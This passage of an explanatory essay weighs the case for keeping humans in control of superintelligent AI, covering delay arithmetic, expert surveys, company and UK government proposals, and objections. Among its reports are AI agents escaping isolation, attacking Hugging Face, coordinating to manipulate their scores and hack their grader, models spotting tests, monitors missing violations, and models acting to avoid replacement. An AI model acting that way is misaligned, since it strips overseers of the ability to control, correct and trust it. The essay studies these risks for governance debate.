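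Whether machines would share the world with people is the hardest of these questions to test. In the energy simulation, all the agents had the same powers, so none could safely ignore the others. A better experiment would make one agent far stronger than its neighbors and let it choose between trading with them, moving to an empty part of the grid, and taking what they have. Researchers could then gradually make the neighbors' work less useful to the strong agent. If it still left them enough to live on when it had nothing to gain from them, that would be modest evidence for coexistence. If it stopped doing so as soon as they were no longer useful, hopes for coexistence based on trade would look much weaker.

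## How these arguments lead to calls for human control

Experiments have not settled what goals a superintelligence would have, so many people conclude that humans should keep control of AI at least until more is known. They mean different things by control, and a measure that secures one kind may not help secure another.

### Four meanings of control

The simplest kind of control is being able to stop a system. It answers premise 7, that a superintelligence can get its way against human resistance, because a machine that people can reliably halt won't get its way for long. But an off switch also makes premise 5 true, and it protects people only while the machine can't get around it. An off switch is still worth having if the habitat argument fails, because a system may need stopping whatever its goals are, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did.

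Being able to correct a system's goals addresses premise 1, because if people can find and replace a mistaken goal, it matters less that training sometimes produces one. Somebody has to notice that the goal is wrong and know how to change it, so an off switch is not enough. Shutting down Wiener's bottle factory would save what was left of the owner's money, but only a better goal would make the factory profitable. The factory never competed with anyone for land or energy, so this kind of control would be useful even if the habitat argument were false.

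People can also limit how capable systems become. This is another answer to premise 7, but it works before a dangerous machine exists. People don't have to trust the goals of a system that could not overpower its operators. Limiting capability also helps with premise 8, since a less capable machine still needs people to run its power stations and would lose more by overriding them. Of the four kinds of control, this one depends most on the habitat argument or a similar one. If capable machines posed no danger of taking over, there would be much less reason to hold back one that could cure diseases, though criminals could still misuse it and people might be unable to check its work.

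In its broadest sense, human control means that people as a whole keep the power to shape their future. As long as they own and run the mines, chip factories and courts, a machine needs their cooperation, which counts against premise 8. But most people who want this kind of control want it for its own sake. Humanity could lose it even if every premise about machines' goals were false. People could hand over one decision after another, or a government could use obedient machines to overpower everyone else. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, from 2023, called for people around the world to decide democratically what limits AI systems should have, though the company said it didn't yet know how to design a process for this.

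These kinds of control can conflict. A company with full control of its AI, including a perfect off switch and complete power over the AI's goals, might use it to rule everyone else, and humanity would then have lost control of its future.

### Control when nobody knows the risk

Someone who doubts the habitat argument may still be unable to rule it out. Each branch of the argument needs six premises. A reader might give each premise of one branch a 60% chance of being true if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all six are true is then 0.6⁶, or about 5%. That is a large chance of losing everything, even though this reader thinks the argument is probably wrong.

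Whether it is large enough to justify slowing down depends on what a delay would cost and how much it would help. A simple comparison needs four assumptions:

- At today's pace, there is a 5% chance that superintelligence will kill all 8.2 billion people alive.
- A one-year delay, spent on safety research, would cut that risk by a fifth, to 4%.
- A safe superintelligence would prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, so each year of delay costs 30 million lives.
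- The delay has no other effects.

The delay then saves 1% of 8.2 billion lives on average, or 82 million, and costs 30 million. It is worth it, even though the machine would probably have been safe anyway. With a starting risk of 1%, the same delay would save only 16 million lives and would not be worth it. In general, if *p* is the risk, *r* is the share of it that the delay removes, *N* is the number of people and *B* is the number of lives lost per year of waiting, a delay of *d* years is worth it when

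*p* × *r* × *N* > *B* × *d*

The table shows the longest delay that passes this test.

| Risk without a delay | Delay removes a tenth of the risk | Delay removes a fifth | Delay removes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 months | 7 months | 1.4 years |
| 5% | 1.4 years | 2.7 years | 6.8 years |
| 20% | 5.5 years | 11 years | 27 years |

These figures cover only people alive now. Including future generations would make the case for delay far stronger. Assuming that the bad outcome is comfortable disempowerment rather than extinction would weaken the case, since people who lose power but stay healthy lose much less than people who die.

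The most important unknown is how much a delay would help. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) has the best answer so far. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to cheat or deceive in interesting ways and researchers could have learned little from them. Current models do these things, so there is much more to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He may be right, but he gives no figure, and a delay that let a less careful developer take the lead could increase the risk. So people can justify a delay without knowing what a superintelligence would want, but they need some reason to think the delay would make it safer.

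The directors of the British government's AI Security Institute made a similar argument to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), they told him that nobody knows how to ensure that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". They added that there is no reliable evidence that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. Neither claim implies that any AI system wants to hurt people.

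A lack of proof that something is safe is weak evidence that it is dangerous. No employer can ensure that staff always act as intended either. The institute's warning is more worrying because AI now does much of the work of building its successors. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. If the agents' mistakes or unwanted behavior carry over into the next model, people may have less chance of catching them with each new model.

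### What experts and the public think

The 5% in the example is also a common answer among AI researchers. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, about 15% of those it contacted. It asked some of them what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. It asked others about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median answer was 10%.

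These answers contradict each other. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. The difference could come from the two groups containing different people, but more probably, mentioning a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The survey is good evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, but it doesn't reliably show how large the risk is. The researchers also answered before AI agents could do a day's work by themselves.

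Individual estimates are no steadier. MIRI quotes two from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, but in April 2024 he said he actually put the existential threat above 50%. The figures may be compatible, since only the lower one has a time limit, but they would justify very different delays.

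The public seems to favor caution. In a poll of 2,000 American adults in the fall of 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked when developers should build superhuman AI. About 64% said developers should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. But an answer that includes the words "proven safe" is hard to reject, and FLI did not tell respondents what they might give up by waiting.

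In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts about control over how AI is used in their own lives, and 55% of the public and 57% of the experts wanted more of it. Someone could want this without having an opinion about superintelligence.

### OpenAI's argument about perfectly aligned AI

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*. They go further than the argument from uncertainty by arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if developers learn to give machines exactly the right goals, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

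People could lose control of a machine even if it does what they intend. Suppose a superintelligence that plans a country's economy has the same goals as its citizens and would stop if they told it to. Each plan rests on more reasoning than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the citizens can't tell a good plan from a bad one. They end up approving every plan because, although they can still turn the machine off, they no longer know when they should.

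A critic could answer that a perfectly aligned machine would know that people want to stay in charge, so it would explain itself clearly and reject any plan that nobody could understand, even at some cost to the economy. This answer works if the machine is perfectly aligned, but people would have to find out whether it was, and its explanations would be part of what they needed to check. A patient who can't judge a surgeon's advice can ask another surgeon, but people who can't judge a superintelligence's advice might need another superintelligence for a useful second opinion.

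The argument applies even if the machine has good goals, so it doesn't depend on premise 1, and the reply that capability doesn't entail hostile goals doesn't refute it. It supports limiting capability so that people keep the power to shape their future. Altman had made a related point to The New York Times earlier that month. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that he said control could pass to AI by accident or by design, and that handing it over would be a "terrible idea."

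### OpenAI's two principles and its measure

Altman and Brockman propose two principles for all leading AI developers. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each new capability threshold. They want all developers to share these rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. They also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

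As a measure of progress they suggest perplexity, which they call OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better.

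A model can't easily appear weaker or stronger on this measure by changing how it answers. But Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who proposed it on 22 November, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect what a model gains by reasoning step by step before it answers. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them.

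Perplexity is also a poor measure of how a model compares with people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even the fairly small models of the time predicted text better than people did, though those models were far from superintelligent. Perplexity could help rank models, but a limit "relative to people" would need a different measure.

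Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman's statement leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, and what would happen to a company that didn't. Altman and Brockman do say that passing the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. Faisal adds that they set no timetable and give governments no role.

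The education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That is harsh, because a duty to demonstrate safeguards would be a real limit once somebody had set a threshold. Until then, though, the principles forbid nothing that any company is doing. OpenAI's actions are better evidence that it would make sacrifices. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its isolated training environment.

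### The Manchester Compact

Burnham made his own appeal on the same day. He told a committee of members of Parliament that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement, and that nations should agree on one principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. He wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" at a summit that November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for it:

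- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

The first guardrail covers both stopping a system and correcting its goals. Openness and independent checks would help people do both in time. The last guardrail is mostly about misuse. None of the guardrails limits how capable AI may become or how fast it may improve itself, though self-improvement is the danger Burnham stressed most. The AI Security Institute is due to publish more detailed standards, which could set such limits.

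The institute is less certain than some of Burnham's language suggests. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he told the committee that the institute believes, but isn't sure, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

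The United States may be the biggest obstacle to the compact, because the G20 normally works by consensus and President Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Other leaders are more sympathetic, and several heads of state issued a joint Call for Control of Frontier AI Models that month. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), FLI's response, urges immediate limits on AI that improves itself.

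### From an extinction warning to speed limits

Earlier appeals named different dangers. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, Amodei and Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because it was so short, people who disagreed about most other things could sign it, but it committed them to very little.

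In October 2025, FLI organized a much more demanding Statement on Superintelligence. Hinton signed this one too, but Altman and Amodei did not. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

Employees of AI companies took a middle position in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared; it later had 1,171. The signatories ask for the ability to slow AI development, but don't yet ask anyone to slow down. They want this ability because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. John Schulman,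 chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing tools for slowing the field without waiting for the government.

Amodei writes in his September essay that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group could do. Those agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet, and his argument does not assume that such agents would want to harm anyone.

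Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve AI and set an overall pace for the most advanced models.

| Appeal | Danger it names | What it asks for | What it assumes about AI's goals |
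|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Human extinction | A global priority, with no specific measures | Nothing |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Loss of work, freedom and control, and possibly extinction | A ban until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it | Nothing |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | AI progress too fast for people to understand or control | American support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing it | Nothing |
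| Amodei, November 2026 | Self-improving AI that outruns safety work | Laws on assessment, testing, access and speed | They may be misaligned |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | AI too far beyond human understanding | Shared limits and proof of safeguards | They may be exactly right |
| Burnham, November 2026 | AI that builds itself without human control | Four guardrails agreed by the G20 | Nothing |

None of these appeals depends on AI systems having hostile goals, so evidence that the systems are friendly would not be enough to answer them. But several don't explain how a disaster would happen. The extinction statement, for example, names only the worst outcome, and the habitat argument is an attempt to explain how it could come about.

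Amodei's speed limit is the most concrete of the proposals. It would legally require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days and is also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Suppose a company finishes a model every six months. A 14-day wait would keep each new model out of AI research for 8% of the time until its successor arrived, while the legal wait would keep it out for between a third and a half of that time. If models arrived every three months, the legal wait would take up between two thirds and all of the time between models. A fixed wait therefore slows self-improvement more as development speeds up, but it would not stop it altogether, because older models could go on helping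 with the research.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of this but thinks Amodei asserts, without showing, that careful companies can make the risks very small. He calls Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Other critics doubt the companies' motives or doubt that anyone could enforce such rules fairly.

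### What the law requires in December 2026

Almost none of this is law. OpenAI's principles are a company's proposal, and the Manchester Compact is still a plan for 2027. Even if the G20 agrees to it, the group's declarations don't normally bind members legally.

American companies have made some voluntary commitments. In September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei welcomed for encouraging outside evaluation across the industry. He also reports that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators inside the company.

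Federal legislation has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though Trump could veto what they pass. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had produced a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, by June, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

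Some states have gone further than Congress. The Institute for Security and Technology lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among recent and pending state laws. It also describes a leading developer's plan to write such rules into federal law and then stop states from making their own. Amodei wants federal law mostly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance with it to shield companies from lawsuits.

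The state laws already in force mainly require companies to describe their safety practices publicly. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, supports these laws but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not limit how capable those models may become.

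## Objections to human control and the answers to them

People who think AI could be dangerous may still object to calls for human control. Some believe people could never control a superintelligence, or that trying to would provoke a fight. Others distrust whoever would control it, or doubt that people should control it at all.

### Whether anyone could control a superintelligence

Nobody has proved that people can control a machine far more capable than themselves. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, points out that computer scientists usually check whether a problem has a solution before they invest in looking for one. He accepts that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe, because they can verify its code. He is concerned with the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he thinks people will get only one chance to control it.

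He illustrates the difficulty with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The passenger has less control as the car understands more. A simple car brakes at once, even in the middle of the highway. A better one pulls over where it is safe. A smarter one guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives on to the next rest stop. The smartest drives to the gym without being told, because it has worked out that the passenger could use some exercise.

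Yampolskiy also offers a short proof that no machine can carry out every possible order. A machine ordered to "Disobey!" can obey only by disobeying. The proof is sound but shows very little, because it also applies to soldiers, whom armies control well enough without giving that order.

His main argument is about how long control would have to last. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks a version he gave in an interview into premises. He compares permanent control to a perpetual-motion machine. Developers would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a century or more, while it modified itself and malicious people interfered with it. Mathematical proofs about software can never give 100% certainty, and a system that modifies itself could store some of its code where no proof would cover it. People could not recover from extinction as they can from an ordinary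 security failure.

The comparison with perpetual motion goes too far, because the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion but no known law requires control to fail. Control doesn't have to be perfect either. If the risk of disaster is 1% a year, people have about a 37% chance of getting through a century without one, but at 0.01% a year they have a 99% chance. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year as safety methods improve, the chance of avoiding disaster forever is about 98%. Yampolskiy would presumably expect the risk to rise as the machine improved. The disagreement is about whether safety methods can keep up with the machine, which no proof has settled.

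The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham, by de Zoete and Burnikell, is more cautious than Yampolskiy. They don't claim that control is impossible. According to The Straits Times, they wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the letter, reports evidence that current methods of control are already under strain:

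- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognized that it was being tested in 85% of the institute's trials, although the testers had tried to disguise them.
- When the same model monitored another AI, it missed 19% of the known rule violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other AI's written reasoning.
- The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, about 700 in all, came from a group of about 1,200 that should have been isolated from one another. The group had coordinated for five days to manipulate its own scores.

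The monitoring result is the most surprising, because the monitor did worse when it had more information. The written reasoning may have contained convincing excuses. Developers could add a second monitor. If each missed 19% of violations and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only about 4% (0.19 × 0.19). But two copies of one model would probably miss the same violations.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists ways for weaker overseers to supervise stronger systems, such as giving the overseers more computing power or having several strong AIs debate one another. It warns that these methods might not work for superhuman systems. People can think only so fast and pay attention to only so much, which limits what they could control even in principle.

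None of this proves that control will fail. Sienicki and Sienicki note that control can remain adequate even if AI capabilities grow faster than people's ability to control them, because it may have started out more than adequate. But there is no agreed way to measure capabilities or control, so people may not know how much of that margin is left.

### Not building it, or limiting what it can do

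If people can't control a superintelligence, they can still decide not to build one. They would then have to control companies and governments, which is a difficult but familiar problem. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank, calls prohibition "a sure-shot way" to keep humanity in control of AI. But a ban is certain to work only if everyone obeys it, and a secret project in one country could be enough to defeat it.

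A less absolute answer is to hold back development where safety methods lag. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls the ability to do this capability restraint and lists it alongside safety progress and risk evaluation. The three depend on one another. A developer with poor safety methods needs more restraint, but without good risk evaluation it won't know when to stop.

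Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, would mainly restrict what AI systems can do and what they can find out. Luuk argues that intelligence alone has little effect on the world, because an agent also needs permission or access to act, and knowledge, which often takes slow experiments to get.

Luuk tests this with a simulated agent that searches for useful ideas. With probability *β*, its measure of intelligence, the agent picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas is useful, its chance of picking a useful one is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. A more intelligent agent with *β*₁ therefore finds useful ideas faster than one with *β*₂ by a factor of

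(*β*₁ + (1 − *β*₁)*r*) / (*β*₂ + (1 − *β*₂)*r*)

If *β*₁ is 0.9, *β*₂ is 0.1 and one idea in ten is useful, the more intelligent agent is 4.8 times as fast as the less intelligent one. It can never be more than nine times as fast (*β*₁/*β*₂), however rare useful ideas become.

Intelligence also doesn't shorten the tests in this model. A perfect agent needed 9.4 units of time to finish in a digital world and 902 in a physical one, where each test took 100 times as long. Requiring permission for some steps cut the more intelligent agent's speed advantage in the digital world from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because intelligence doesn't shorten the wait for permission either. For example, if one agent needs 100 days for a task and another needs 10, the second is ten times as fast. If both must also wait 10 days for approval, they take 110 and 20 days, and the second is only 5.5 times as fast.

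The model supports Luuk's case for approval steps, but its limit of nine depends on how well people choose ideas. If they could pick out the best idea only once in a thousand tries, a perfect agent could be up to 1,000 times as fast. A real superintelligence might also design quicker tests. The simulated agent always waits for permission, while a clever machine might hack or talk its way past the people who grant it. Luuk counts that as a gain in control rather than a use of intelligence, but intelligence would surely help a machine do it. Luuk accepts that approval steps offer less protection where everything is digital. They are therefore a good way to limit systems that can't yet get around them, but people would still need to decide whether to build one that can.

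### Whether control would cause the conflict

Human control could help cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. As Clark's veto argument shows, people's ability to stop or change a machine threatens its goals, so tighter control could give the machine more reason to resist.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. They intend these rights to protect people, because a machine that profits from dealing with people has something to lose by going to war with them.

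An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose people and a machine each get 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1. Now suppose enforceable contracts let them trade, which raises what each gets from peace from 3 to 5. That is more than the 4 from a surprise attack, so neither side has a reason to attack if it expects the other to keep the peace. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, so the contracts don't guarantee peace.

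Salib and Goldstein doubt that simply promising not to switch a machine off would work as well as trading with it. People would give up something valuable and get nothing in return, so they would be tempted to break the promise, and the machine could see that. Trade gives both sides a reason to keep the arrangement going.

The historian Dagomar Degroot, in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways* (2026), sees echoes of imperialism and colonialism in the way people exploit increasingly capable machines. He wants people and AI systems to adapt to each other's needs, and he thinks this could give humanity a bright future alongside more capable minds.

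But rights would also give machines power. A machine with property could legally buy computing power and hire people. If AI systems began with 0.1% of the world's wealth and their wealth grew by 20% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, they would own half of everything after about 45 years. Any legal protection against being switched off would protect dangerous machines along with harmless ones. Trade would also stop restraining a machine once people had nothing it wanted, which is also why trade alone could not be relied on to keep people alive.

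Another difficulty with Degroot's proposal is that people could not meet the needs of a machine that always had a use for more land and energy.

Developers can make control less threatening without giving it up. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that define what a model has learned) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly because some models had acted in tests to avoid being replaced. A machine that expects people to store it rather than delete it may have less reason to fight, and people can still turn it off. This would not reassure a machine with urgent work to do, since it can't work in storage. But the promise takes little effort to keep, and people could reverse it much more easily than they could take back property rights granted to machines.

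### Who would hold the controls

Control over a superintelligence would be an enormous power, and somebody would have it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, turn this into a dilemma:

1. AI that was better than people at practically all intellectual work could probably overpower humanity.
2. If it were misaligned, instrumental convergence would give it a reason to do so.
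3. If it were aligned, it would do what the people in charge of it wanted.
4. Those people could then overpower everyone else, perhaps by manipulating whole populations into accepting them as leaders.
5. They could not do this with a misaligned machine, because they could not direct it.

Making AI more obedient therefore makes a takeover by machines less likely and a takeover by people more likely.

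The second step is the most disputed. Sharadin objects that extreme power may be no more useful to a machine than a moderate amount. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that this depends on the goal. Someone who wants to have fun tonight doesn't need much power, but a machine that wants to maximize pleasure can always use more. They also answer an objection like Grace's, that a trained system may run on many separate habits. They reply that an AI this capable would be able to plan, and that a good planner would see that power is useful. That is likely, but an agent can see that power is useful and still not seize it, as Thorstad's example of refusing to rob banks illustrates. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the argument is credible.

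A simple formula shows when the trade-off matters. Let *a* be the chance that the machine obeys its operators, *m* the chance of disaster if it doesn't, and *u* the chance that the operators misuse it if it does. The total risk is

(1 − *a*)*m* + *au*

Suppose *m* is 50% and *u* is 10%. Raising *a* from 50% to 90% increases the misuse risk from 5% to 9% but reduces the total risk from 30% to 14%. Obedience makes people safer as long as the machine would be more dangerous on its own than in its operators' hands. If a would-be dictator were in charge, *u* might be higher than *m*, and obedience would then increase the total risk.

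Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the dilemma can be escaped. Some kinds of alignment need not make misuse easier, though they think many current techniques probably do. For example, a machine could refuse to help anyone seize power, including its owners. But its owners might then be unable to correct it if it refused them by mistake. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think good governance is especially important for preventing misuse.

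Governments face the same problem with one another, since the country with the best AI might dominate the rest. Rendall and colleagues warn that this country might also lose control of the machine, which could then dominate everyone. Burnham answers, in the statement from the Prime Minister's Office, that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public." An elected government is a better choice than a company because voters can remove it. But people in other countries can't vote it out, and its own voters might not be able to either if it had an obedient superintelligence.

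### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some critics think talk of human extinction mainly helps the companies that build AI. *The Politics of Superintelligence*, an essay by James O'Sullivan, and articles in the British newspaper Byline Times make this charge. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which appeals to investors. Large companies can also follow complicated safety rules more easily than small competitors can. And attention to a future disaster may distract from harm AI does now, such as putting people out of work or spying on them.

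The charge is common enough that politicians have addressed it. In a letter quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the former British minister Darren Jones wrote that views of the danger ranged from the end of humanity to "marketing hype" by companies about to sell shares. He called for an international treaty whichever view was right. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) likewise thinks people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it become a cover for protecting American companies or escalating rivalry with China.

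Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He answers that the company has tried to put caution ahead of speed and profit. He also argues that building AI carefully is better than leaving it to authoritarian governments.

A company's motives don't determine whether its warnings are true. Many people who give the same warnings have no AI to sell, and companies can also profit by playing down a danger, as tobacco companies did for decades. Asking who would gain from a proposed rule is more useful. A compulsory wait between models would delay Anthropic's products, which suggests Amodei means what he says. But the wait would also delay Anthropic's competitors, and could protect whichever company was ahead when it began.

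The critics' best point is that companies shouldn't write their own rules, and many people who fear AI agree. In September 2026 a group of safety and consumer organizations asked the United States Senate for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies. This proposal answers much of the charge about motives without assuming that the danger is invented.

### Whether people deserve to stay in charge

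A few prominent people in AI question whether humans should remain in control. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, expects AI to succeed humanity and thinks people should prepare for this rather than resist it. He argues that nobody can speak for all of humanity and make everyone stop developing AI. In his view, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent beings will then tend to gain resources and power. He suggests that people could think of AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them.

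Grace's point that money and allies often matter more than intelligence counts against the last step of Sutton's argument. Even if Sutton is right about all four steps, they support only the claim that AI will take over at some point. People could still have good reason to delay their successors, or to be choosy about them, just as doctors try to postpone death even though everyone eventually dies.

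Elon Musk wrote in 2014 that he hoped people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, and he used the image again in October 2026. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. Musk meant the image as a warning in 2014, but it can also be used to endorse the handover, because calling people a bootloader leaves open whether they should accept that role.

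The philosopher Émile Torres calls views like Sutton's "pro-extinctionist". Torres distinguishes between extinction in which our species leaves successors and extinction in which it leaves none. People who say they want to prevent human extinction may mean only the second kind, and so may be content for machines to replace everyone now alive. The distinction lets us ask them which kind they mean. When asked whether humanity should survive, most people are presumably thinking of themselves and their children.

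Yudkowsky and Soares could accept very different successors to humanity if those successors cared about one another and had lives worth living. But they think a superintelligence built with current methods would probably not be like that. It might fill the world with machinery that served some pointless goal, with nobody left to enjoy anything. Sutton's comparison with offspring is weak for the same reason. Parents can't reliably choose their children's values, even though children inherit human brains and grow up among people who love them. Developers would have even less to rely on with a superintelligence.

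Another objection to human control is that AI systems might have moral standing, meaning that their interests would matter for their own sake. If a machine can suffer, people may wrong it by retraining it or switching it off whenever they like. Degroot points out that researchers have found patterns inside language models that seem to correspond to particular concepts. These patterns may be evidence that the models represent the world, but not that they feel anything, and nobody has a reliable test for whether they do.

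Even a small chance that AI agents can suffer is hard to ignore when there are so many of them. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. If there were a 1% chance that such agents could suffer, ignoring their interests would be, on average, like ignoring those of 300 beings that certainly could.

Even if an AI system had moral standing, that would not settle who should be in control. Children and hospital patients have moral standing, and other people make decisions for them. Governments quarantine people who have dangerous infections but have done nothing wrong. An AI system could have a claim to decent treatment while people kept the power to stop it. Critics could object that training it to be content with this arrangement, though it may seem kind, is like raising a person to enjoy servitude. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara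 Garza recommend not creating machines whose moral standing is unclear. Following that recommendation would avoid the problem, which would be another reason to hold back.

### Control in name only

People could also lose control without any machine resisting them. They might keep every off switch and every legal power but stop using them, because AI does the work faster and nobody has time to check it.

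AI companies show how this could begin. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* says that people at these companies still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, while AI agents write code, run experiments and sometimes propose ideas. It adds that nobody knows how far or how fast this delegation will go, and that progress could slow down or speed up.

According to ai-monitor's summary of the British letter, for each day an OpenAI researcher works, AI agents under that researcher's direction do almost six eight-hour days of work, up from half a day at the start of 2026. In January, a researcher who did nothing else could have spent two hours checking each hour of the agents' work. By November, that had fallen to about ten minutes.

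Anthropic's automated monitor flagged about 100,000 records of what its agents had done, and people looked at about 50 of them. Suppose 100 of the flagged records showed something serious. If people chose 50 at random, they would have a 5% chance of seeing at least one of the 100. They would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Anthropic presumably doesn't choose at random, and the chance would be far better if the monitor put the worst cases first. But people would be depending on the monitor to rank the records correctly, and the institute's tests show that an AI monitor can miss a lot.

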